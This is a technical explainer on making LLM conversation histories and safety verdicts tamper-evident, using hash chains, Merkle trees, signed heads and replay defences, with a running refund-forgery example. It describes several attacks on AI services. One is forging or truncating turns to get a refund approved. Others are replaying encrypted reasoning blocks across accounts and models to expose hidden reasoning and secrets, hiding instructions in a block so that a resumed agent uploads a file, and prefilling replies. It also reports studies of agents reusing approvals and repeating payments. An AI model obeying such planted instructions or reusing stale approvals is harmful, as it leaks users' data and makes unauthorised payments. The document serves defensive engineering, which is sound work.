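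An auditor who has only the chain head, h_40, needs the whole transcript to verify it and has to recompute the chain from h_0, because the head is 32 bytes long and doesn't contain the turns.

To check only turn 2, the auditor could get h_1 from someone else, but would still need turn 2 and every later turn. The source of h_1 doesn't have to be trusted, because finding a different h_1 or turn 2 that leads to the same head is infeasible. The last turn is the easiest to check because it requires only h_39 and the turn itself.

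### Anyone can recompute a chain

Computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever rewrites turn 2 can also compute f731 and 2d80 and replace the original values with them. The new chain is as consistent as the old one.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain revealed the tampering at nine. It missed only the final entry, because no later hash depends on it. But they appear to have left the later hashes unchanged. A forger who recomputed those hashes would have gone undetected at all ten positions.

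The researchers also tested ten forks, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge. The chain detected none of them, because each version is consistent by itself. Comparing the logs with hashes published earlier revealed all ten.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes the same limit in a design for robots controlled by a language model. The design chains the records of the robot's safety decisions, but an attacker could still delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. The design therefore periodically signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection. A high-risk deployment might do this after every privileged action, while a simulator might do it only at the end of each mission.

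### Storing, signing or publishing the head

Removing the latest turns, known as truncation, leaves a shorter chain in which every hash is genuine. Suppose turn 4 of the refund conversation records that the manager refused. A customer who removes that turn has a valid chain ending in h_3 and can ask the model to answer again. The customer could also keep both versions and continue each separately, which creates a fork. The table shows what happens in each case, depending on where the head is.

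| Chain head | Latest turns removed | Two diverging versions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept only with the history | Not detected | Not detected |
| Stored by the server | Detected | The server accepts the first continuation and rejects the other, or records both as branches |
| Signed and carried by the client | Not detected, because the older head has a valid signature | Not detected, because both heads have valid signatures |
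| Published at intervals | Detected if a published head covers the missing turns | Detected once a published head covers the point where they diverge |

A server that stores the head can leave the conversation text with the client. When a request arrives, the server recomputes the chain and compares the result with the stored head. After the reply, it saves the new head only if the old one hasn't changed in the meantime. For the service in the earlier cost estimate, which has 300 million stored conversations, three copies of the heads would take about 29 GB, compared with 18 TB for the text.

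If the connection drops before the client receives the reply, the server's head will be one step ahead of the client's copy, so the server must keep the newest turns until the client confirms it has them. A stored head also doesn't protect against someone who can write to the server's database, because they can replace the head with one that matches a forged history.

A signature prevents a forger from making a new head, but it doesn't show whether a head is the latest. In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by restoring an older, genuine copy of an agent's saved state, including an outdated policy. One of the defences they tested, MemLineage, signs every memory entry, but the attack still made the agent leak data in all ten trials because the old entries had valid signatures. Another defence stored hashes of approved tool descriptions alongside the state, so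 the attack restored the old hashes too.

Publishing the head also protects against the server's operator, who could otherwise rewrite both the conversation and the stored head. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one hash per batch of log entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They measured the computation needed for 100 such entries on a test network and estimated the fees for a log of 100,000 actions. The table assumes one action per second.

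| Actions per published hash | Longest unprotected period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper linked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Most chat services wouldn't need a blockchain. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, storage that prevents overwriting is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies can use a timestamping service or public log that they both trust. A blockchain is more useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

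A published hash also doesn't preserve the conversation. If nobody keeps the text, the hash shows only that a record existed. An operator can delay publication to leave more time for changes, so someone has to notice when an expected hash is missing.

### Checking an agent's saved state before each query

Jin and colleagues built a system that checks hashes before the model acts. It covers an agent's tool definitions, standing instructions, notes and transcript. A guard program runs beside the agent in protected hardware, and a ledger on separate machines holds the hashes. Each query goes through four steps:

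1. The guard hashes the agent's saved state.
2. It compares the result with the latest hash in the ledger and stops the query if they differ.
3. The agent works from the copy that the guard has just checked.
4. The guard sends the hash of the new state to the ledger and saves the change locally after the ledger confirms it.

The ledger numbers its entries and accepts a new one only if its number is one higher than the last. If two copies of the agent try to add entry 12, one of them fails, which prevents a fork. If someone removes the latest turns from the transcript, the transcript's hash no longer matches the newest entry.

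In 20 trials, the system stopped every attempt to change a tool description or restore an old state. None of the five other defences the researchers tested stopped both kinds of attack. The system also withstood 140 attacks on the guard, the ledger connection and the saved records.

The researchers found that the original agent software did other work between inspecting a request and sending it. In four tests, they changed a tool during that gap, and the software used the changed version every time. After they added a final check at the moment of sending, the software never used the changed version. A chat service that compares hashes before generating a reply likewise needs to ensure that the model doesn't receive a conversation that was changed after the comparison.

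Giovanny and colleagues cite this work as showing a running time of about 1.02 to 1.04 times normal. The current version of the paper reports higher figures, so they may have used an earlier one. Across five coding tasks, total running time was 1.03 to 1.08 times normal, or 1.02 to 1.07 times with variation in the model's speed removed. The shortest task took 9.2 seconds instead of 8.5, and the longest took 55.9 seconds instead of 54.0.

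These figures include much more than the time spent hashing. Most of the extra time went to work on the agent's own machine, including encoding the state and writing encrypted records. Communicating with the ledger took only about 60 milliseconds per trial, but the machines were in the same data centre, and a distant ledger would take longer. The agent also has to stop if it can't reach the ledger.

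The system hashes the whole state each time, so hashing takes longer as the state grows. In a separate test, the time per step rose from 45 to 97 milliseconds as the state grew from 733 to 2,911 KB. Without protection, each step took 22 to 23 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues suggest using a hash chain for the transcript so that the amount of work depends on how much has changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds to record an action in a hash chain.

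### Proving one turn with a Merkle tree

Suppose the customer wants to prove to a consumer protection agency that the assistant wrote turn 2, without revealing the rest of the conversation. With a hash chain, the agency would also need every later turn. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each turn separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. For a conversation with four turns:

t1 = H(turn 1), t2 = H(turn 2), t3 = H(turn 3), t4 = H(turn 4)

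p = H(t1, t2)

q = H(t3, t4)

root = H(p, q)

The customer gives the agency turn 2, t1 and q. The agency computes t2 from the text, combines it with t1 to get p, and combines p with q to get the root. If this root matches one that the shop has signed or published, turn 2 was part of that conversation. The agency doesn't need to see the other turns.

The proof stays small as the conversation grows. A conversation of four turns needs two hashes, and one of 1,024 turns needs ten, or 320 bytes. With a hash chain, proving turn 2 of the longer conversation would require revealing the 1,022 later turns.

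A hash can still reveal a short message. If turn 1 could only be "yes" or "no", the agency could hash both and see which matches t1. The service can prevent this by adding a long random value to each turn before hashing it, and revealing that value only with the turn. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each action's content with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three actions out of a thousand. But the system derives the keys for a batch from one batch key, so anyone who gets that key can read the whole batch.

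The tree also needs a rule for incomplete pairs. *Agent Flight Recorder* repeats the last entry, so three turns give the same root as those three turns with the last one repeated. Its entries contain sequence numbers that would expose the repetition. A chat service that uses this rule should include the number of turns in the data it signs.

A Merkle proof shows that a turn is genuine, but the turn's meaning may depend on turns that aren't shown with it. "Fine, please go ahead" could mean that the customer accepted either a manager's review or a refund. So even with a Merkle tree, the safety checker still has to read the whole conversation.

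A service can also make publication cheaper by putting the heads of many conversations into one Merkle tree and publishing only the root. For 10 million conversations, each customer would need a proof of at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Publishing one root per minute would cost about $3.30 a day at the estimated fee on the cheaper network.

### What VCT records

In VCT, the user and the server both sign one hash for all of the user's conversations. The system combines hash chains with Merkle trees. Xing and colleagues designed it for a user with one or more devices, a server that runs the model and stores the conversations, a third party such as an auditor, and people who receive shared excerpts. Either the user or the server may cheat. For example, a user might try to blame the server for an answer it never gave, or a server might alter an old answer.

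The basic unit is one question with its answer:

node hash = H(previous node hash, question, answer, model settings, file information, time)

If the user edits an old question or asks for another answer, VCT starts a new branch and keeps the old one. A Merkle tree combines the heads of all branches in a conversation, and a second tree combines the roots of all conversations in the account. The user and the server sign the root of the second tree. When the user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces it with a deletion marker containing a hash of the old root, so the deletion leaves a record.

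The server stores the conversations, while each device keeps only the latest signed account root and a few other small items. After each exchange, the server sends a new root and a proof that it follows from the previous one. The device checks the proof against its stored root before signing the new one.

VCT has four security goals:

- **Integrity.** Nobody can add, remove or change an exchange, branch or conversation undetected.
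- **Consistency.** The user's devices should either agree on the history or obtain evidence that the server gave them different versions.
- **Verifiable sharing.** A recipient can check an excerpt without access to the rest of the account. VCT puts the selected exchanges into a new chain, and both sides sign its head.
- **Non-repudiation.** Neither side can later deny a record it signed.

To detect a fork, two devices update their histories and then compare their signed roots over an encrypted connection. If the roots differ, the devices keep both as evidence against the server. But VCT's procedure for checking this evidence accepts any two different roots with valid signatures. An honest server signs a new root after every exchange, so a dishonest user could present Monday's and Tuesday's roots as a fork. An auditor should therefore also ask whether the server can prove that one root led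 to the other.

Xing and colleagues measured a Python prototype, excluding model, network and disk time. An update adds an exchange, starts a branch, or creates or deletes a conversation. A merge combines changes from several devices.

| Account | One update | One merge |
|---|---|---|
| At most one short conversation | About 0.3 ms | About 0.3 ms |
| 20 conversations with very short messages | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms |
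| 100 conversations with very short messages | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations with 21 KB per exchange | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

The prototype recomputes more of the account than the design requires, so a better implementation should be faster. Comparing two devices' roots takes about 0.3 milliseconds regardless of the account's size. A proof that a conversation belongs to an account is 64 bytes if the account has five conversations and 256 bytes if it has 100.

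VCT's storage overhead is low only for long exchanges, because the security data stays about the same size regardless of message length. It would add about 10 percent to two messages of 1,000 bytes each. In the researchers' test with very short messages, it took up three times as much space as the text.

VCT provides evidence afterwards of what the user and the model said, but it doesn't protect the model's input. It records a question only after the server has returned an answer, and the node has no separate field for the system prompt or tool definitions. A dishonest server could show the model a forged turn 2 and still record the real one. Both sides would then sign a correct record of the visible conversation, even though the model had read something else.

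An intruder who altered the server's database could also cause harm before VCT detected the change. In the refund case, turns 1 and 2 form the last recorded exchange when the customer sends turn 3. If the intruder has altered turn 2, the server's proof should no longer match the root on the customer's device. But the device checks that proof after the model has answered, and by then the shop may already have paid the refund. To protect the input, the server would have to recompute the chain and compare it with a trusted head before it runs the model.

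## How commercial services tie hidden reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have clients carry the model's hidden reasoning in a form the clients can't read or change. In 2026, outside researchers tested how firmly each company had tied this reasoning to the conversation it came from.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers hide this text from users, partly because a competitor could train its own model on it, a practice called distillation. The reasoning can also contain private data, or harmful information that the final answer leaves out.

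The model may need its reasoning again later. Suppose the refund assistant thinks through the shop's rules and then calls a tool to look up the coat order. The model stops while the shop's server runs the tool. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude continues the same reply when the result arrives, so its earlier reasoning has to be in the context. A stateless API keeps no copy of that reasoning, so the provider sends it to the client in encrypted form, and the client returns it with the next request.

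Anthropic calls this package a thinking block. It has a readable field, which is empty by default on newer models, although developers can request a summary. A second field, the signature, holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. When the client sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature and rebuilds the original text. If a client adds text to the empty readable field, the API ignores it.

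The encryption stops a client from changing the reasoning inside a block. It doesn't tie the block to a conversation unless the provider also includes information about that conversation, for example as associated data.

### Intact blocks in the wrong conversation

The cryptographer Matthew Green tested encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic over a weekend and published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, May 2026). The services returned an error when he changed any of the encrypted data or moved a field from one block to another. But both accepted unchanged blocks in the wrong order, in a different conversation and in a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks across models, while Claude did so less consistently. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning.

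Acceptance doesn't prove that the model read the block, and most of the replayed blocks had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and after Green moved the block to a session on another account, the same number appeared there without any prompting. He had little success beyond that. When he told a model not to reveal something, it mostly complied, even after he moved the block.

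Green reported the results to both companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green thought this response was mostly fair. He had only recovered information he had put in himself. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts.

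Green also found that the length of a block and the time before a reply can both reveal something about a secret the model has reasoned about. Tying the block to its conversation doesn't prevent this.

### The August study

Panfilov and colleagues followed up Green's work by testing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026. All three accepted blocks from other conversations and other accounts. The table shows how far blocks could also move between models.

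| Provider | Which models could use another model's blocks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | All the tested models, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all earlier generations |
| Google | All the tested models |

Moving hidden reasoning between models did the most damage, because a provider's cheaper models often have weaker safeguards than its best ones. It let the researchers recover reasoning the providers had meant to hide. They had no original text to compare with, but the recovered text was usually about as long as the reasoning the provider had reported.

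Private data was at risk because programmers often publish logs of their agents' work. The researchers collected 6,708 public sessions containing 315,320 blocks. A language model screened the recovered text and flagged sensitive data in 328 sessions, or 4.9 percent. Of the 912 distinct items, 704 came from real user sessions and the rest from benchmarks, some of which use invented people. The items from real user sessions included 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

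Sixty-four of the 704 items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of the user, and others from text the user had deleted before publishing the log. Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause, because the model restated the sensitive data in its reasoning to remove it from the visible text. A user who checked all the readable text could therefore still publish a password contained in the hidden reasoning.

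The researchers also showed that a reasoning block could carry instructions that the next user couldn't see. In a proof of concept, an agent that resumed a shared session followed them and uploaded a file to an outside server. The encryption proved that one of the provider's models had written the reasoning, but not that it belonged in that session. Similarly, a safety verdict can be genuine but attached to the wrong transcript.

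The providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues credit changes by the providers but don't describe them.

### How tightly to tie a block

Apart from storing the reasoning on the server, Panfilov and colleagues propose adding the user and the conversation to what the encryption authenticates, and they set out a design in their Appendix A. The simplest part is including an account identifier, which the server compares with the account making the request. If they differ, the server rejects the encrypted reasoning block, so one user can't use another's blocks. The server doesn't need to store anything for this check.

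Tying a block to its conversation is harder, because users have good reasons to branch a conversation, shorten it or move it to a cheaper model. The appendix therefore avoids a tie to the full transcript and links each block only to its session and the block before it:

link for block n + 1 = H(user ID, session ID, H(reasoning in block n, salt 2), salt 1)

The salts are extra inputs to the hash. A provider would include the link in the next block's associated data. If the client shortens the conversation, a Merkle tree over the blocks lets the provider verify the remaining ones.

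Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still replay an entire conversation in its original order. A more important gap for the refund case is that the formula hashes the reasoning but not the visible turns, so changing turn 2 from "needs approval" to "approved" would leave every link valid.

They also suggest that a provider should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this doesn't fit a stateless API, where the client resends all earlier blocks with each request. The server would also have to remember which blocks it had already seen.

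None of this protects logs that are already public. For those, the appendix recommends retiring the old keys, which also stops honest users from resuming old sessions. Providers could soften this by reissuing blocks during a transition period to customers who prove that a session is theirs. Encryption also can't stop the model from repeating its reasoning to a user, because the model must be able to read that reasoning. The researchers leave that problem to training.

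### Anthropic's prefix check

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic introduced a stricter way of tying reasoning to its conversation, which it calls preserved thinking. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason. Users could previously make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. The API now compares the content before each returned block with what originally preceded it. Anthropic's developer page, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists this content as the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message.

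This covers the visible turns that the formula in Appendix A leaves out. Suppose the refund assistant replies to "Fine, please go ahead" in turn 4 by passing the case to a manager, and its reply includes a thinking block. If the client later sends that block back with an altered turn 2, the block fails the check.

By default, a failed check produces an error and Claude doesn't answer. The developer can instead tell the API to drop the failing blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can use many more output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

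According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error message usually identifies what changed, such as the tool list or the first message that differs. A single hash of the whole prefix couldn't show this, so the API must compare against a more detailed record. The same page lists ordinary programming habits that cause the error, such as inserting a reminder for one turn and then removing it, rebuilding the tool list, or summarising old turns while keeping the recent ones and their reasoning.

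Because honest programs edit history too, Anthropic started with new accounts, where it saw the most abuse.

| Model | Accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Enforced | Only if the request chooses an error or removal |

The developer documentation also lists Mythos 5.1 among the models with preserved thinking, but the help article's table of accounts leaves it out.

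According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), developers with older accounts have been able since September 14 to ask the API to report blocks that fail the check while still passing them to the model unchanged. This lets developers find the edits in their own traffic before they turn on enforcement. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers, similarly advises developers to audit transcript edits by having the API drop mismatched blocks and logging the results.

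A fault in the verification can also interrupt legitimate conversations. In January 2026, before the prefix check existed, some users got invalid-signature errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between the company's own API and two cloud platforms while it worked on a fix. Even after the fix, blocks that one platform had issued during an eight-hour window could still fail on another.

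### Ties to the model and the account

Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. The table shows the rules for its newer models on its own API.

| Model that wrote the block | Other models that can read it |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Only the other of these two |
| Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | The other of these two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
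| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

More capable models can therefore read reasoning from these models, but weaker ones cannot. The trouble in July came from passing reasoning to a weaker model. But every Claude model can read blocks from the older models, namely Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors.

Blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic gives two reasons: a leaked transcript no longer exposes the reasoning inside it, and banned users can't continue their collected transcripts from new accounts.

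Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 aren't on that list. If someone publishes a complete log from Opus 5.5, the prefix check alone won't stop another customer from continuing it, because nothing before the blocks has changed. Anthropic tells developers who remove a secret from a history to also remove every thinking block after the secret first appears. That is also good advice for published logs, given what the August study found in them.

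An "account" here means an organisation or a cloud project. All the shop's customers share the shop's account, so this tie doesn't separate one customer's conversation from another's. The prefix check provides most of that separation, because a block from the scarf conversation won't match the coat conversation.

When a reasoning block comes from the wrong model or account, the API drops it without an error and Claude answers anyway. This makes it easy to switch models during a conversation. The API doesn't change the client's copy of the history, so the blocks work again if the conversation returns to a model that can read them.

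### What OpenAI and Google are known to bind

Much less is public about the other two providers, OpenAI and Google. Panfilov and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, no provider had described its encryption in detail. Their attacks later stopped working, which shows that both companies changed something, but several fixes would have had that effect. A provider could have tied each block to its conversation, blocked transfers between models, or trained the weaker models to refuse. Only the first would detect an altered turn 2.

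Google calls its version thought signatures. They were the most portable of the three in the July tests, working in other conversations, in other accounts and with every Gemini model tested. Google documents a way for developers to skip signature validation, so a signature field in a request doesn't show that Google checked the history. Unless OpenAI or Google documents that its encrypted reasoning is tied to the preceding turns, a developer should assume that the encryption protects only the reasoning.

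### Why a forged text history still gets through

Even Anthropic's check protects only the reasoning, not the whole conversation. According to its *Thinking* page, each request that sends thinking blocks back gets a prefix check, which implies that a history without thinking blocks gets none. The rest of Anthropic's documentation is consistent with this. The API reference, *Messages*, shows callers supplying assistant turns as plain text. Outside tool use, developers may leave out the reasoning from earlier turns. They can also add a turn from another provider's model as text.

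One fix Anthropic recommends after a failed check is to remove all the thinking blocks, keep everything else and try again. This works against distillation because anyone who removes the blocks also loses the reasoning they wanted to copy, but someone forging a refund approval loses nothing because they don't need the reasoning.

The table shows how the documented rules apply to the refund conversation on Fable 5.2. Turns 2 and 4 each begin with a thinking block, and the customer is about to send turn 5.

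| What the client sends | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Turn 2 now reports an approval, and both blocks are present | The block in turn 4 fails, so the API returns an error or drops it |
| Turn 2 now reports an approval, and both blocks are missing | No check, so the model reads the forged turn |
| The refund tool has a higher limit, and both blocks are present | Both blocks fail |
| The visible text of turn 4 now reports an approval, and both blocks are present | Both blocks should pass |
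| Turns 3 and 4 are missing, and the block in turn 2 is present | The remaining block should pass |

The fourth row holds because a thinking block comes before the visible reply in the same turn, so its prefix doesn't include that reply. The reply is protected only once a later turn contains another block. In the original refund example, the customer alters turn 2 before turn 4 exists, when nothing yet protects the reply. The model's input would then contain its own reasoning about a manager's approval next to a reply that reports the approval as given, and the model might not detect the contradiction. The hash c in a verdict record avoids this gap because it covers everything up to and including the newest message.

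A shop can't close the gap by rejecting conversation histories with missing reasoning blocks. Claude skips reasoning on requests it classifies as simple enough, so an unaltered conversation can also contain turns without a block.

The prefix also doesn't include the tool choice setting. This no longer matters for most of these models, because they reject forced tool calls. Haiku 5.5 still accepts them, so a safety verdict on a Haiku conversation would have to cover that setting separately.

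### The end of prefilled replies

Anthropic no longer lets callers write the beginning of Claude's next reply, a way of forging assistant text called prefilling. The API reference gives the example of a multiple-choice question followed by the opening words of the answer, so that Claude only has to supply the letter. Prefilling can also make a model begin its reply by agreeing to do something it would normally refuse.

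Claude 4.6 and later models, and Mythos Preview, return an error if a request ends with a partly written assistant turn, called a prefill. Earlier Claude models accept a prefill only when their reasoning is switched off. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that all the Gemini models they tested accepted prefills.

Like the similar rules at OpenAI and AWS Bedrock, Anthropic's doesn't stop a forgery earlier in the conversation, such as the altered turn 2.

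Anthropic's message threads, in beta since November 2, 2026, protect plain text better. The API keeps the conversation on the server, so the client has no old turns to alter. But a developer can presumably still start a thread with an invented history, as with any other request. A thread also expires five minutes after its last request, so if the customer takes longer to reply, the shop has to send the whole history again.

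## Stopping an old verdict from being used again

On Monday the refund conversation passes the check, and the server issues a verdict record. The record's tag still verifies on Tuesday, even if the verdict is no longer in force, because neither the record nor the key has changed.

Old web cookies can be reused in the same way. *Securing Rails Applications*, the security guide for the Ruby on Rails web framework, describes a site that keeps a customer's credit in an encrypted cookie. The customer copies the cookie, spends the credit, then puts the old copy back and has the credit again, even though the encryption is intact. The guide advises developers to keep the balance in a database instead.

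### Four replays of the refund verdict

On Tuesday morning, the shop tightens the checker's policy so that a person must review any conversation about a refund above 200 euros. The customer then resends the unaltered conversation with Monday's record. The context hash c still matches, but the record contains policy version 17 and the server now requires version 18. For this check, the server needs only one setting for the whole service, the required version number, and doesn't have to store past requests.

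In another case, the policy stays the same, but the customer removes the manager's refusal in turn 4 and sends the first three turns with their original record. The hash, policy version and account are all correct. The record also contains the turn number, 3, but the server can reject it only if it has stored the fact that the conversation already reached turn 4. An expiry time doesn't solve this. Once the record expires, the server checks the three turns again and probably allows them, because there was never anything wrong with them.

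Agent software can cause the same problem when it restores a saved state after a crash. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) made an agent remove malicious code from a project, scan the clean version and then restore the old files. The agent still had the passing scan result and released the infected version. A hash of the scanned files would have shown that the restored files were different. A hash wouldn't help with the refund, because the old verdict matches the restored turns.

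A record can also be reused on another account. Suppose the checker allows a refund request partly because the customer's account has no history of fraud. A customer with a history of fraud could copy the conversation word for word and attach the same record. If the account details aren't in the context, c still matches. The record therefore needs an account identifier, which the server compares with the login rather than with anything the client writes in the request. A conversation identifier similarly prevents reuse in another chat on the same account. Without these identifiers, even strong encryption doesn't prevent such reuse, as Panfilov and colleagues showed with reasoning blocks.

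In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a tag that covered the agent and session as well as the tool call. It stopped every tested reuse of an approval by another agent or in another session, although Wang constructed the session mismatches instead of capturing them from real use. The tag made almost no difference when an approved command had unexpected effects, such as saving a file the user hadn't meant to include.

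A manager may approve the 240-euro refund once, and the customer or the agent may use that approval twice. A random single-use number in the record prevents this if the server keeps a list of the numbers it has already accepted. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that had permission to delete one customer's data. After they restored the agent to an earlier state, it reused the approval to delete another customer's data. A service that checked only the signature accepted the reused approval, while one that kept a record of use always rejected it. Tying the approval to a named customer would also have stopped this misuse, but it would not stop a second payment with identical details.

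| Replay | Field that stops it | What the server compares it with | Memory of past requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same context after a policy change | Policy version | The current policy version | No |
| Earlier state after a later refusal | Turn number | The conversation's latest turn | Yes |
| Verdict moved to another account or chat | Account and conversation identifiers | The login and the current conversation | No |
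| One approval used twice | Single-use number | The numbers already used | Yes |

Checking an expiry time also requires a clock but no memory. It limits how long someone can reuse a record, but not how many times before the record expires.

### What a server without memory can't detect

A fully stateless server decides whether to accept a request using only the request, the server's own keys and settings, and the current time. If it receives the same valid request twice before the expiry time, it accepts both. A random number in the record doesn't prevent this, because the server keeps no list of the numbers it has already received.

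The same reasoning applies to an older state. A stateless server has no record of the manager's refusal, and the turn number in the old verdict record is old but correctly signed.

The memory needed for single use can be small. The service in the earlier storage estimate handles 10 million conversations a day, with ten replies in each. If every reply needs a verdict that expires after five minutes, and each single-use number takes 16 bytes, the server needs to remember

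100,000,000 ÷ 86,400 = about 1,157 numbers a second

1,157 × 300 seconds × 16 bytes = about 5.6 MB

The server can forget each number when its record expires, so storing the numbers takes little space. But all the machines that might receive the record have to agree on which numbers have been used. According to the Ruby on Rails guide, looking up such numbers in a database defeats the purpose of keeping session data in a cookie.

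### Early data in TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 involves the same choice between speed and memory. Normally, the browser and the website exchange fresh random values before the browser sends its request, so an attacker can't replay an old connection. A browser that has recently visited the site can use a ticket from the earlier connection to send a request in its first message, without waiting for this exchange. An attacker can copy this request, called early data, and send it again because it doesn't depend on a fresh random value from the website.

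The IETF described three defences in RFC 8446 in 2018. Its 2026 replacement, RFC 9846, lists no technical changes to them. Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, explains how they work:

| Defence | What the servers keep | Cost across several data centres | What an attacker can still replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use tickets | All unused tickets, deleting each one when it is used | They need a shared ticket database | Nothing, if the database is consistent |
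| Recording recent openings | A value from each opening message within a time window | One data centre handles each ticket and the others refuse its early data, or each keeps a separate list | Nothing with the first option, or one copy per data centre with the second |
| Time window | Nothing, because the ticket can carry its creation time | None | Any number of copies within the window |

The time window is typically about ten seconds, to allow for network delays and inaccurate clocks. That could permit billions of replays on a large system, so a time check alone isn't enough. At a minimum, each server instance must accept the same early data at most once. Even then, a service with 50 instances could process 50 copies.

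A restarted server that has lost its list should refuse early data until its recording window falls entirely after the restart. Likewise, a chat service that has lost its list of used numbers in a restart should reject verdicts issued before the restart. Restoring a database backup creates the same danger, because numbers used since the backup was made will appear unused. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report in which this happened to a single-use token in HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets.

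TLS can't prevent every duplicate. An attacker can copy early data to a second server, which processes it, while the first server rejects the original. If the browser then resends its request over the completed connection, the website performs the action twice. Rescorla therefore says clients must send data early only if it is safe to repeat, and applications must handle duplicates themselves.

*Using Early Data in HTTP* (Thomson, Nottingham and Tarreau, 2018) turns this into a rule for web requests. By default, browsers may send only requests in early data whose methods the web standard defines as safe, such as GET, which fetches a page. If a request still seems too risky, the server can reply "425 (Too Early)", and the browser tries again without early data. Only the destination server can determine what a request will do, so a relay can't make this decision alone. Cloudflare, a large web-traffic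 company, applies the rule cautiously. According to its documentation, *0-RTT Connection Resumption*, the feature is off by default and doesn't support POST, the method that websites typically use to submit an order.

A chat service can make a similar distinction. For a text reply that triggers no actions, a short expiry may be enough, because repeating the reply uses some computing time but pays out no money. A refund needs a record of which verdicts have been used, and every machine must check it.

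### When a fresh token repeats the same approval

Even a perfect list of used numbers doesn't stop an approval from being used twice if the server can issue another number for it. Suppose the shop pays the refund, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, and the server finds the manager's approval and issues a new single-use token. Although each token works only once, the customer gets two refunds, for a total of 480 euros.

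*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents repeat an action when its outcome is unclear. The test covered 282 high-risk actions, four kinds of uncertainty and three families of models. In 39.8 percent of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again. The rate was 58 percent after a lost confirmation and 46 percent after a timeout. These figures don't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use, because every run included a deliberately uncertain outcome.

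Ordinary single-use tokens allowed a duplicate in all 4,036 of these cases. Xu and colleagues prevented this by creating one lasting record for each human decision, which included the number of permitted uses. A new request for the same decision retrieved the existing record instead of creating another. The design worked equally well whether the client carried a signed copy of the record or the details stayed on the server, because the protection came from the server's memory and not the token's format.

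If the server pays before recording the payment, a crash between the two steps can still cause a second payment. If it records the payment first, the crash can leave the customer unpaid. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 test workflows between the two steps. Recovery failed in 90 when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. These results show that changing the order isn't a solution, but they don't predict how often such crashes occur, because the researchers caused them deliberately.

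Xu and colleagues instead use three states: issued, prepared and committed. The server marks an approval as prepared before it calls the payment service, and as committed when it receives confirmation. The call includes a fixed reference number, called an idempotency key, computed from the approval record, the permitted use and the tool. If the server retries, it sends the same key, and the payment service returns the earlier result without paying again. The approval record can limit how many calls the server starts, but the payment service has to recognise the key to prevent a duplicate payment.

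The model shouldn't choose this key. Zheng and colleagues tested an agent whose simulated bank rejected repeated transfer numbers. After each restore, the agent generated a new number, so all ten restores led to duplicate payments. The ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, takes the simpler approach of using up an approval even if the tool fails. This avoids uncertainty about whether a retry is allowed, but the manager has to approve the refund again after every failed attempt.

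### Retries, regenerated answers and branches

If the customer's connection drops, the browser may send "Fine, please go ahead" again. This is a legitimate retry, and the server should ideally return the saved reply. If it hasn't saved one, it can generate a text reply again, but it must not repeat any tool calls that have already run.

A request to regenerate an answer is different because the customer wants a new answer. The context is the same, so the old verdict may still apply. But the turn counter has advanced, and the request looks like an attempt to remove the latest turn. The server should therefore require an explicit instruction to regenerate, then start a new branch with its own identifier and counter.

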